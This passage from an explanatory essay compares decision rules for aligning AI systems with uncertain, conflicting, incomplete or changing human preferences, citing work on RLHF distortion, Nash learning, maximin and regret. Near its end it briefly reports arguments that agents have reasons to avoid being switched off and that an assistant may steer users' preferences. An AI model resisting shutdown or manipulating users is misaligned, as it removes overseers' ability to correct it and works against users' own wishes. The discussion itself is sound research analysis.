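when there are many possible responses. The construction extends the chatbot example. One special response is worth 1 to a small minority and nothing to everyone else. All the other responses are worth a small amount $\epsilon$ to the majority and nothing to the minority. The size of the minority is chosen so that every pair of responses splits the annotators evenly. The data are then the same whichever response is special, so a method can only guess. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the special response becomes $D(\beta)$ times as good as the others. At $\beta=4.6$, the best guarantee is a distortion of about 2.07 with ten responses, 2.31 with a hundred, and 2.34 in the limit.

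The bound grows with $\beta$ because less noisy choices reveal less about how strong the preferences are. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the formula becomes nearly linear and the bound approaches 1, but the designer would need far more comparisons to measure the win rates.

When each user makes several comparisons, an elaborate method might find the special response from patterns in individual users' answers. The bound still applies to any method that rarely chooses a response that would lose a majority vote against every other response. Gölz and colleagues note that most respected voting rules have this property.

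Nash learning from human feedback reaches the bound exactly. Instead of fitting a reward function, it looks for a policy whose responses win as often as possible against the toughest rival policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This is a maximin rule in which the opponent chooses a competing policy rather than a reward function. If majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the solution randomizes among the three.

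The proof is short. Write $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the Bradley–Terry curve, and $W(x)$ for the average utility of response $x$. The curve lies below two straight lines, one on each side of zero. Averaging over users gives

$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\le\beta\big[L\,W(x)-\ell\,W(y)\big],\qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}.$$

Both players in the Nash game have the same options, so the Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any permitted policy, including the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest average utility. The left-hand side is therefore at least zero on average when $x$ comes from the Nash policy and $y$ from $\pi^*$. Rearranging gives $W(\pi^*)/W(\pi_{\text{Nash}})\le L/\ell$, which equals $D(\beta)$.

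The table compares the methods' worst cases at $\beta=4.6$. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model.

| Method | Free to move away from the starting model | Required to stay close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least 2.34 | At least 2.34 |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF | Between 3.1 and 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

These figures don't show which method would do better in an ordinary population, where both may be far from their worst case.

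### Staying close to the starting model

When a KL limit keeps the policy close to its starting model, Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy inside that limit, so the limit itself doesn't count as a loss. The limit still matters because it can force the policy to choose among responses that the reward model ranks badly.

Their proof uses three kinds of response. With $\beta=10$, the numbers are as follows.

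| Response | Utility to 0.045% of users | Utility to everyone else | Average utility | Wins per 100,000 comparisons with the popular response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 0 | 1 | About 1 | – |
| Passable | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 35 |
| Niche | 1 | 0 | 0.00045 | 50 |

Users prefer the passable response to the niche one 73% of the time. But if the popular response appears in the data more than about 3,100 times as often as either of the others, comparisons with it dominate the other two responses' Borda scores, and the reward model ranks niche above passable. This mistake is harmless if the policy can give the popular response. If the starting model instead gives the niche and passable responses half the time each and virtually never gives the popular one, the KL limit prevents the policy from shifting to the popular response. RLHF then moves the policy towards the niche response, although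 the passable one's average utility is about 220 times as high.

The example is extreme because a gap that large requires the starting model to give the popular response with a probability far below one in a trillion. Otherwise RLHF could raise that probability enough to earn a reasonable average utility. Developers often ask people to compare responses that the model itself produced, which makes such a mismatch between the model and the comparisons less likely. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the starting model. The only lower bound they know for that case is the one for unconstrained RLHF, about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large.

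They also prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if some pairs of responses appear together more often than they would if each response were drawn independently. This could affect Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, because it fits the same kind of score to users' comparisons and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming that preferences are symmetric. For any two responses, a user whose utility difference is a given amount above the average must be as common as one whose difference is the same amount below it. If the average difference is zero, the users on either side then cancel out and the vote splits evenly. Raising the average difference raises the win rate. So whichever response wins a majority also has the higher average utility:

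$$\text{sign}\big(\bar u(x)-\bar u(y)\big)=\text{sign}\big(P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\big).$$

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues chooses the reward function that scores the winner higher in as many comparisons as possible. Ordinary reward training also tries to match the size of each majority, which causes its bias towards undecided users. The sign estimator recovers the order of average utilities but not the gaps between them. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard in general, so Aouad and colleagues replace the abrupt switch between right and wrong with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training. The estimation error falls with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

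The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people based on real survey respondents. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, estimated each person's chance of preferring one answer to another for 43,834 pairs, and the researchers fitted a utility function to each person's results. They treated the average of these functions as the true average preferences. With 200,000 training comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average preferences was 41° for the sign estimator and 63° for standard reward training. The sign estimator ranked less than 8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with roughly 13% for standard reward training.

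The simulated preferences didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method tolerates some violations. But a language model produced all the preferences, and real users may disagree more sharply or less symmetrically. The sign estimator also fails in the example Aouad and colleagues use to criticise RLHF. The option that 70% of users slightly like and 30% strongly dislike wins 51% of comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks it first too. The method removes one source of bias, but it can't detect a minority's strong dislike of an option that the majority slightly likes.

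### Ignorance and fairness

A designer might use maximin for two quite different reasons. She may not know people's utilities and want to guard against the worst possibility:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{u\in\mathcal U(P)}W_u(\pi).$$

Or she may know everyone's utilities and want to protect the group that fares worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{g}V_g(\pi),$$

where $V_g(\pi)$ is the average utility of group $g$. The algebra is nearly identical, but in the first formula at most one of the profiles is true, whereas in the second all the groups exist.

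The news app's designer can choose policy A (10, 0), B (7, 3) or C (4, 4). If she doesn't know whether readers want entertainment or information, maximin selects C. If she then learns that they want entertainment, she should switch to A, because no readers want information. Suppose she learns instead that 60% of readers want entertainment and 40% want information. She is no longer uncertain, but if she wants to protect the worst-off group, she will still choose C, although its average utility is 4, compared with 6 for A. Only a view about fairness can justify that choice, such as that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has less.

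Better data can remove one reason for maximin, which is uncertainty about what people want, but people may still disagree, which is the other reason. Personalisation avoids having to trade one group off against another, because an app can give each reader the policy they prefer, but the app still has to know what each reader wants.

The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. He argued that they would give priority to the worst off, as the maximin rule does. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment but assumed that people had an equal chance of being anyone, and he concluded that they would maximise average utility. So not knowing their own place doesn't by itself lead people to maximin.

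A rule that suits an individual facing uncertainty may also be wrong for a society. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, cites the economist Peter Diamond for this point and gives an example. Under certain conditions, a planner who maximises total welfare but worries that everyone's beliefs about the world may be mistaken adopts one person's beliefs instead of combining them all.

### Training for the worst-off group

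In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF. It alternates between sorting annotators into groups and fitting a reward model to each group, then trains the policy to raise the lowest group reward. Group-robust preference optimisation, from the same year, applied a similar idea to DPO, giving more training weight to the groups whose preferences the model fits worst.

A model that predicts a group's preferences poorly doesn't necessarily treat that group badly. If one group answers at random, no model can reduce its average prediction loss below 0.69, so training would keep giving that group extra weight without benefit. Comparing group rewards instead brings back the problem of choosing how to normalise them.

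The groups can also be hard to find. Aouad and colleagues used the sorting procedure from MaxMin-RLHF to estimate average preferences. Dividing the simulated people into two groups improved on standard training, but the results got worse with three or five groups.

Halpern and colleagues report that, even in simple models, one comparison per person doesn't give enough information for an objective that protects the worst off. If votes split evenly between two responses, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly favour one and half the other. The designer needs to know which is true. Two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of user, under some conditions on how their utilities depend on features of the responses.

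Later work treats protection of the worst off as a matter of degree. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) maximises average utility subject to a limit on how badly any person or group may fare. It assumes each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. A single vector $\psi$ can then summarise a model's effects, and person $n$ with weights $\theta_n$ gains $\theta_n\cdot\psi$ compared with choosing between each pair of options at random. Average utility and the limits are linear in $\psi$, which makes the problem much easier to solve.

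The news app shows what such a limit costs. Each row maximises average utility while guaranteeing both groups a minimum.

| Guaranteed minimum | Policy | Entertainment readers | Information readers | Average if 60% want entertainment | Average if 99% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| 2 | ⅓ A, ⅔ B | 8 | 2 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 3 | B | 7 | 3 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| 4 | C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

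No policy guarantees more than 4, so the last row is the maximin policy. Raising the minimum from 2 to 3 lowers each entertainment reader's score by one point, and raising it from 3 to 4 lowers it by another three. A designer who sets the minimum at 3 protects the smaller group while avoiding the three-point loss.

### Can a small group decide for everyone?

Maximin ignores how many people are in each group. If the app has 1,000 readers and only ten want information, maximin still selects C over A. Those ten gain 4 points each, 40 in total, while the other 990 lose 6 each, or 5,940. One reader with unusual tastes could have the same effect if the designer treated that reader as a group. The choice of groups can therefore decide the outcome. People also have a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction if doing so makes them count as the worst off.

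A defender can reply that the number of people on each side shouldn't always decide the matter. If the ten readers needed the information to avoid serious harm, making the app slightly more entertaining for the others would be a poor reason to withhold it. This reply is convincing when the worst-off group is below some minimum that everyone should have, but much weaker when the group is already doing well and would gain only a little.

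Minimax regret across groups would select the mixture of A and B worth (8, 2), which leaves each group 2 points below its own best result. This equalizes sacrifices instead of outcomes, but it also ignores group size. Wojtowicz and colleagues discuss random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and follows that person's preferences. If 60% of readers want entertainment, they would get 7.6 on average and the others would get 1.6. Each group's influence is proportional to its size, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences. However, the average utility is 5.2, compared with 5.4 for B, which also gives the smaller group nearly twice as much.

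Some complaints that RLHF neglects minorities don't depend on fairness. If 30% of users lose ten times as much as the other 70% gain, an ordinary utilitarian would also side with the 30%. The pooled reward gets this case wrong because it barely reflects how much they lose. A designer can correct that by measuring the strength of preferences, without giving the worst-off group special priority.

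## What must be true for each approach to work?

Maximum regret is calculated over the feasible set, so it does not limit regret under a reward function outside that set. A designer who relies on maximum regret therefore needs the true reward function to be in the set or close to it. The set must also be narrow enough for the guarantee to be useful, and a reward function must be able to describe people's preferences.

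### When the feasible set leaves out the truth

In the engine example, suppose reward function A is right and people judge one period at a time, so 67% of them favour keeping a high-mileage engine. The designer wrongly assumes they are judging long-run value. Never replacing the engine is best under every reward function that fits her assumption, so she calculates a maximum regret of zero for that plan. But an operator who starts with a high-mileage engine and follows the plan loses 2.31.

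To discover the mistake, the designer needs another kind of evidence. For example, she could ask people how far ahead they were looking. Collecting more answers would only measure the 67% more precisely. Checking how well the model fits wouldn't help either, because with two actions at each mileage, the long-run model can reproduce any percentages perfectly. If no reward function fitted the answers, she would know that an assumption was wrong, but finding one that fits doesn't confirm her assumptions.

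She could also widen the set to allow for both models of choice. Suppose she still assumes, for the one-period model, that keeping a high-mileage engine is worth between 0.20 and 1.06 a period.

| Models of choice allowed | Plan with the smallest maximum regret | Guaranteed maximum | Loss if people judged one period and A is right | Loss if people judged the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run only | Never replace | 0 | 2.31 | 0 |
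| Both | 43% chance of the replacement plan, otherwise never replace | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.15 |

The second guarantee is weaker, but it holds under either model. It costs the operator 1.15 if the long-run model was right all along.

A set that only just misses the truth does limited damage. If some reward function in the set is within $\delta$ of the true one, $r^*$, at every step, then

$$\text{Regret}_{r^*}(\pi)\le \text{MaxRegret}(\pi)+\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

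If the two reward functions differ by at most $\delta$ per step and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the values they give the chosen policy differ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, and the same limit applies to the best policy. An error of 0.1 per step can therefore increase the regret by as much as 2 at a discount factor of 0.9, as in Syed and Schapire's bound, and by as much as 20 at 0.99, so small errors matter more in long tasks.

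Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that the usual models of choice match people's behavior closely enough. Adding random noise to a perfect decision-maker doesn't reproduce systematic effects such as loss aversion or sensitivity to how a question is worded. A designer could add known biases one at a time but might miss an important one. They suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This would allow for an operator who looks one period ahead because planning further takes effort. It is still an assumption about how people think, though a more plausible one than perfect planning.

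The chosen form of reward function may also be unable to express the true objective. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't represent the value of keeping a promise unless the state records the promise. A designer can allow utilities that depend on the whole history, but then the data rule out much less. If a person buys ten apples and then two oranges, the data fit a utility that assigns 1 to that exact sequence of purchases and 0 to every other.

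### How wide to make the set

Suppose the designer estimates that keeping a high-mileage engine is worth 0.40 a period and allows for an error of up to $w$ in either direction. The replacement plan is better whenever the true value is below 0.57.

| Allowed error, $w$ | Probability of the replacement plan | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 79% | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.37 |
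| 1.0 | 59% | 3.01 |

As the set widens, the guarantee gets weaker and the plan approaches a coin toss. The survey can't tell her which row to use.

She can, however, work out the value of $w$ at which the decision changes. The replacement plan has no regret anywhere in the set as long as $w$ is at most 0.17, so she only has to judge whether her estimate could be wrong by more than that. This is easier than choosing a width from scratch. If she is unsure, asking whether the payoff is above 0.57 would be more useful than a careful argument about $w$.

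It also helps to report the result for several widths. Manski calls contradictory predictions "dueling certitudes" when they rest on different assumptions and each is presented as certain. Two teams analysing the engine survey could easily produce such predictions if one assumed that people judge single periods and the other that they judge the long run. Weaker assumptions could avoid the disagreement but might not favour either plan.

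### When no policy does well in the worst case

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, shows how little a robust rule can achieve when the set is too wide. He measures loss by proportional regret, the share of the attainable value that a policy gives up:

$$\text{PropRegret}(\pi\mid R)=\frac{V_R^*-V_R^{\pi}}{V_R^*-V_R^{\min}}.$$

Here $V_R^*$ is the value of the best policy under reward function $R$, and $V_R^{\min}$ is the value of the worst. Proportional regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Under A, an operator who never replaces a high-mileage engine loses 2.31 out of a possible 9.31, a proportional regret of about 25%. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number or adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change it, so this version, unlike the earlier one, doesn't need a meaningful zero.

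Turner proves that if the feasible set contains both a reward function and a reversed copy of it, every policy has a proportional regret of at least one half under one of them. Reversing a reward function turns its best policy into its worst and its worst into its best, so

$$\text{PropRegret}(\pi\mid -R)=1-\text{PropRegret}(\pi\mid R).$$

If a policy loses 30% of the attainable value under $R$, it loses 70% under $-R$. The two losses always sum to 100%, so every policy loses at least half the attainable value under one of them. This still holds if $-R$ is rescaled or shifted, because neither change affects proportional regret. The only exception is when the agent's choices make no difference to $R$.

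Any set whose only constraint is that rewards have the same limits in every state meets this condition. If each reward can be anywhere between $a$ and $b$, replacing every reward $R(s)$ with $a+b-R(s)$ gives a reversed function that is also in the set. This is true even if the limits are 0.49 and 0.51. At a discount factor of 0.9, every policy is then worth between 4.9 and 5.1, so half of the attainable value is at most 0.1. A designer who cares about the absolute loss needn't worry about that set, although Turner's theorem applies to it. Proportional regret is useful for checking whether the evidence favours any direction, but it doesn't measure how much is at stake.

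Evidence about direction can help a lot. The engine survey rules out a reversed copy of A, because under that reward function people would have preferred replacing the engine. If A and B are the only candidates, choosing the replacement plan with probability 0.55 keeps proportional regret to about 11% under both. The set of candidates must exclude enough opposites, but it can still contain several reward functions.

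### Relying on later correction

Developers might accept a wide set at first because they expect to correct the system once they see it make mistakes. Turner examines a generous version of this plan. The supervisor learns the true reward function after $t$ steps and can then give the agent any policy she likes. If the agent can always get back to its starting point within $k$ steps, its proportional regret is at most

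$$1-\gamma^{\,t+k},$$

whatever the true reward function is. To see why, suppose the agent returns to the start after the correction and then acts optimally. At worst, it has lost everything it could have gained in the first $t+k$ steps, and those steps make up a fraction $1-\gamma^{t+k}$ of the total weight. With five steps before correction and five to return, the limit is about 10% at a discount factor of 0.99 and 65% at 0.9. If only the long-run average matters and the agent can get from any state to any other, a temporary mistake costs nothing.

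The argument fails if the agent can't return to where it started. Suppose a robot must go through one of two one-way doors, and its designers will tell it which room they wanted only after it has gone through. They can then change its policy, but they can't put it back outside. Whichever door it takes, its proportional regret is 1 if they wanted the other room. Turner shows that an early irreversible choice can make the worst case as bad as possible, however soon the correction comes. Tossing a coin would reduce the expected proportional regret to one half here, but the robot could have done that without any correction.

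Worst-case regret also ignores how many options a choice leaves open. Suppose the left door leads to one room and the right door leads to a corridor with nine. There are ten candidate reward functions, each assigning 1 to a different room and 0 to the rest. A robot can be corrected successfully in nine of the ten cases if it goes right, but in only one if it goes left. Yet both choices have a maximum regret of 1, so a robot that minimises maximum regret and can randomise would choose each door with equal probability. A Bayesian who thinks the ten functions are equally likely would go right.

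Turner therefore moves away from worst-case regret in such environments. His own method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i^*(s,a)-Q_i^*(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

$Q_i^*$ is the best value achievable for auxiliary goal $i$ after the action, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the robot may wait outside, going left gives up nine of the ten goals and going right gives up one, so the penalty for going left is nine times as large, ignoring the small loss from delay. Turner reports cautious but effective behaviour in simple simulated worlds, even with randomly generated goals. However, the list of goals acts partly as a prior. If nine of the ten goals concerned the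 room on the left, the penalty would favour going left.

The plan also depends on the agent accepting correction. Turner acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume that a supervisor can install any policy. He argues in his thesis that agents pursuing most reward functions have reasons to avoid being switched off.

### People who cannot rank their options

A feasible set normally means that the person has one reward function and the designer doesn't yet know which. This interpretation requires the person's preferences to be complete, so that for any two options she prefers one or considers them exactly equal.

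Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that real preferences have gaps. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, yet not regard them as equal. One sign of a gap is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. If the options were equal, an extra $100 in one country would settle it.

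*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) represents a person with incomplete preferences by several utilities. She prefers one option to another only if it is better by some of her utilities and no worse by the rest. Otherwise she can't rank them. A designer could learn what these utilities are from more data, but could never learn which one is right, because the person has all of them.

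Forcing a person to choose can mislead a system that learns from her choices. Suppose a reader judges news stories by entertainment and information. When she has to choose, the weight she puts on entertainment varies from choice to choice, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the remaining weight goes to information. Story X beats story Y by 3 points for entertainment and loses by 2 for information, so she picks X whenever the weight on entertainment is above 0.4, which happens about 84% of the time. Story Z beats Y by half a point on both, so she always picks Z. With equal weights, X and Z have the same advantage over Y, yet a Bradley–Terry model would rate Z much higher than X. Benavoli and colleagues show that a perfectly consistent person can appear to make mistakes in this way, and that her choices look noisiest where her utilities conflict.

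In one version of the off-switch game, a robot that is certain about a person's utilities has no reason to defer to her if she is not allowed to answer "I can't compare these." Allowing that answer removes the problem, because deferring to a rational person is then never dominated. This guarantee is modest because few actions dominate any others when a person has several conflicting utilities, so acting without asking may not be dominated either.

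Choices sometimes reveal that people's preferences have gaps. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option a range of utilities and treat two options as incomparable if their ranges overlap. If 55% of people choose one of two options, the share who prefer it could be anything from 0 to 55%. But suppose a candidate gets 55% of the vote when listed first and 51% when listed second. Ballot order shouldn't affect anyone's preferences, so at most 51% prefer this candidate and at most 45% prefer the rival. At least 4% of voters must be either indifferent or unable to rank the two.

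Beresteanu and Rigotti apply the idea to two Ohio Supreme Court races in 2018. The ballot didn't show the candidates' parties, the order of the candidates varied between precincts, and more than 20% of that day's voters skipped these races. They find the order had a noticeable but small effect. Developers could run a similar test by changing which of two responses annotators see first.

### Rules for a person with several utilities

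Suppose the news app has a single reader, whose two utilities give policies A, B and C values of (10, 0), (7, 3) and (4, 4). The four rules are harder to justify here than when the designer just doesn't know the reader's preferences.

Point-optimisation would choose one of her utilities and ignore the other. Bayesian expected value would need the probability that entertainment is her true standard, but there is no fact about which standard is her true one. A 60% weight could still express how much entertainment matters to her, if she agreed to it. Maximin and minimax regret no longer protect her from the designer's mistake. They can serve as compromises, since B is at most 3 points short of the best policy by either standard. But these compromises treat a point of entertainment as equal to a point of information, a comparison she can't make.

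Two weaker rules still make sense without a common scale. One discards only dominated policies, so it keeps A, B and C. The other keeps only the policies that are best by at least one utility, which are A and C. It should also keep B if she accepts weightings between her two standards, because some weightings make B best. Neither rule picks a single policy, so the system has to leave the final choice to her, or keep the current policy unless another is clearly better.

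Applying these rules one step at a time can still cause harm. Suppose the app runs A, switches to C and then switches to a version of A with more adverts, worth (9, 0). She can't rank the two policies in either switch, but she ends up with something plainly worse than A. Decision theorists use sequences like this, called money pumps, to argue that rational preferences must be complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from recent work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, which forbids accepting an option worse than one already turned down. The app would then reject the last switch, because it had already given up A. The rule works only if the system remembers what it turned down.

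A system that asks questions also needs to allow for options the user can't rank. If a minimax-regret system makes her choose between two such options, A and C, and she picks A arbitrarily, it discards every weighting that favours C. Its calculated regret falls, although it has learned nothing about what she wants.

### In defence of the preference model

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward can be appropriate for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, because people are usually willing to trade off the values relevant to those tasks. They object to using a single reward for a general assistant that affects many parts of someone's life.

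Benavoli and colleagues extend the model. In a simulation, their learner recovered the general shape of two hidden utilities, or standards for judging options, from 100 choices among 60 options. The simulated person could keep both options when neither was better by every standard. This shows that a system can learn incomplete preferences in principle. But a real person may have more than two standards, and might not know when to say that she can't compare two options.

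Some apparent gaps in people's preferences may also be ignorance. Beresteanu and Rigotti note that people may be unable to rank options because they lack information about the options or about their own preferences. Many of the Ohio voters would probably have had a clear preference if the ballot had shown the candidates' parties. But the woman choosing between political freedom and material security might know everything relevant and still be unable to decide. A designer can distinguish the two cases by giving people more information and time, then checking whether the order of the options still affects their answers. If it doesn't, it was reasonable to treat the set as ignorance.

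The system often has to act, and any action trades one value against another. An app that must put one story at the top of its page is an example. Someone therefore has to choose a weighting, but this doesn't show that the reader already had one for the system to discover.

### Preferences that change

All four rules assume that the candidate reward functions stay the same whichever policy the system follows. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence against this. People judge the same medical treatment more favourably when they read about survival instead of mortality. They may express different preferences when choosing between two things than when pricing them. They often come to like an option more after choosing it, especially if their first preference was weak. Asking someone dozens of questions about what matters to them may therefore create some of the preferences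 they report.

An AI system that people use every day can have a larger effect on their preferences. Suppose a reader of the news app puts 40% of her weight on entertainment and the rest on information. A and C are each worth 4 to her, and B is worth 4.6. If a month of A raises the weight on entertainment to 80%, A becomes worth 8. A system that maximises her satisfaction at the end of the month would choose A, even though she initially preferred B.

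Regret doesn't resolve this case, because A's regret is 0.6 by her original preferences and zero by her new ones. Better data about both sets of preferences wouldn't show which should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which an assistant that adds up rewards across instructions has an incentive to steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy.

Defenders of the preference model can handle some changes in what a person wants by aiming at her informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more and had thought about it. This works if she stops trusting a news source because she learns that it made things up. It doesn't help if she takes up an art form to learn to appreciate it, since neither her earlier nor her later taste is better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that fixed preferences are a reasonable assumption for short interactions.

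Kanwal and Tran propose treating alignment as control over how preferences develop, with limits on manipulation and a requirement that people endorse the changes on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold a system to standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. A rule against changing readers' tastes to raise their ratings would exclude A without settling which of her preferences count. But people would have to agree on such a rule and decide what counts as breaking it, so several interpretations might remain.

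### The assumptions compared

The table assumes complete and stable preferences, which all four rules need in their usual form.

| | Point-optimisation | Bayesian expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feasible set** | One estimate that is accurate wherever optimisation leads | Includes the truth or something close to it | Includes the truth, but no far-fetched disasters | Includes the truth, but few pairs of opposites |
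| **Prior** | None, though a convention may choose the estimate | Credible probabilities, especially where the data can't help | None | None |
| **Scale across candidates** | Not needed | Common scale | Common scale and zero | Common scale |
| **Baseline** | Not needed, though RLHF often penalises moving away from a reference model | Not needed | A meaningful zero or a trusted policy to compare with | The best available policy under each candidate |
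| **Computation** | Ordinary planning or training | The same, using the average reward, but harder if the system can learn before acting | Linear programs for small problems, an adversary for large ones | NP-hard in general, and training needs good estimates of regret |
| **Typical failure** | The system exploits errors in the estimate | An arbitrary prior decides the outcome | One extreme candidate decides the outcome, and the rule may ignore useful data | An unused option changes the choice, or a wide set leads to a coin toss |
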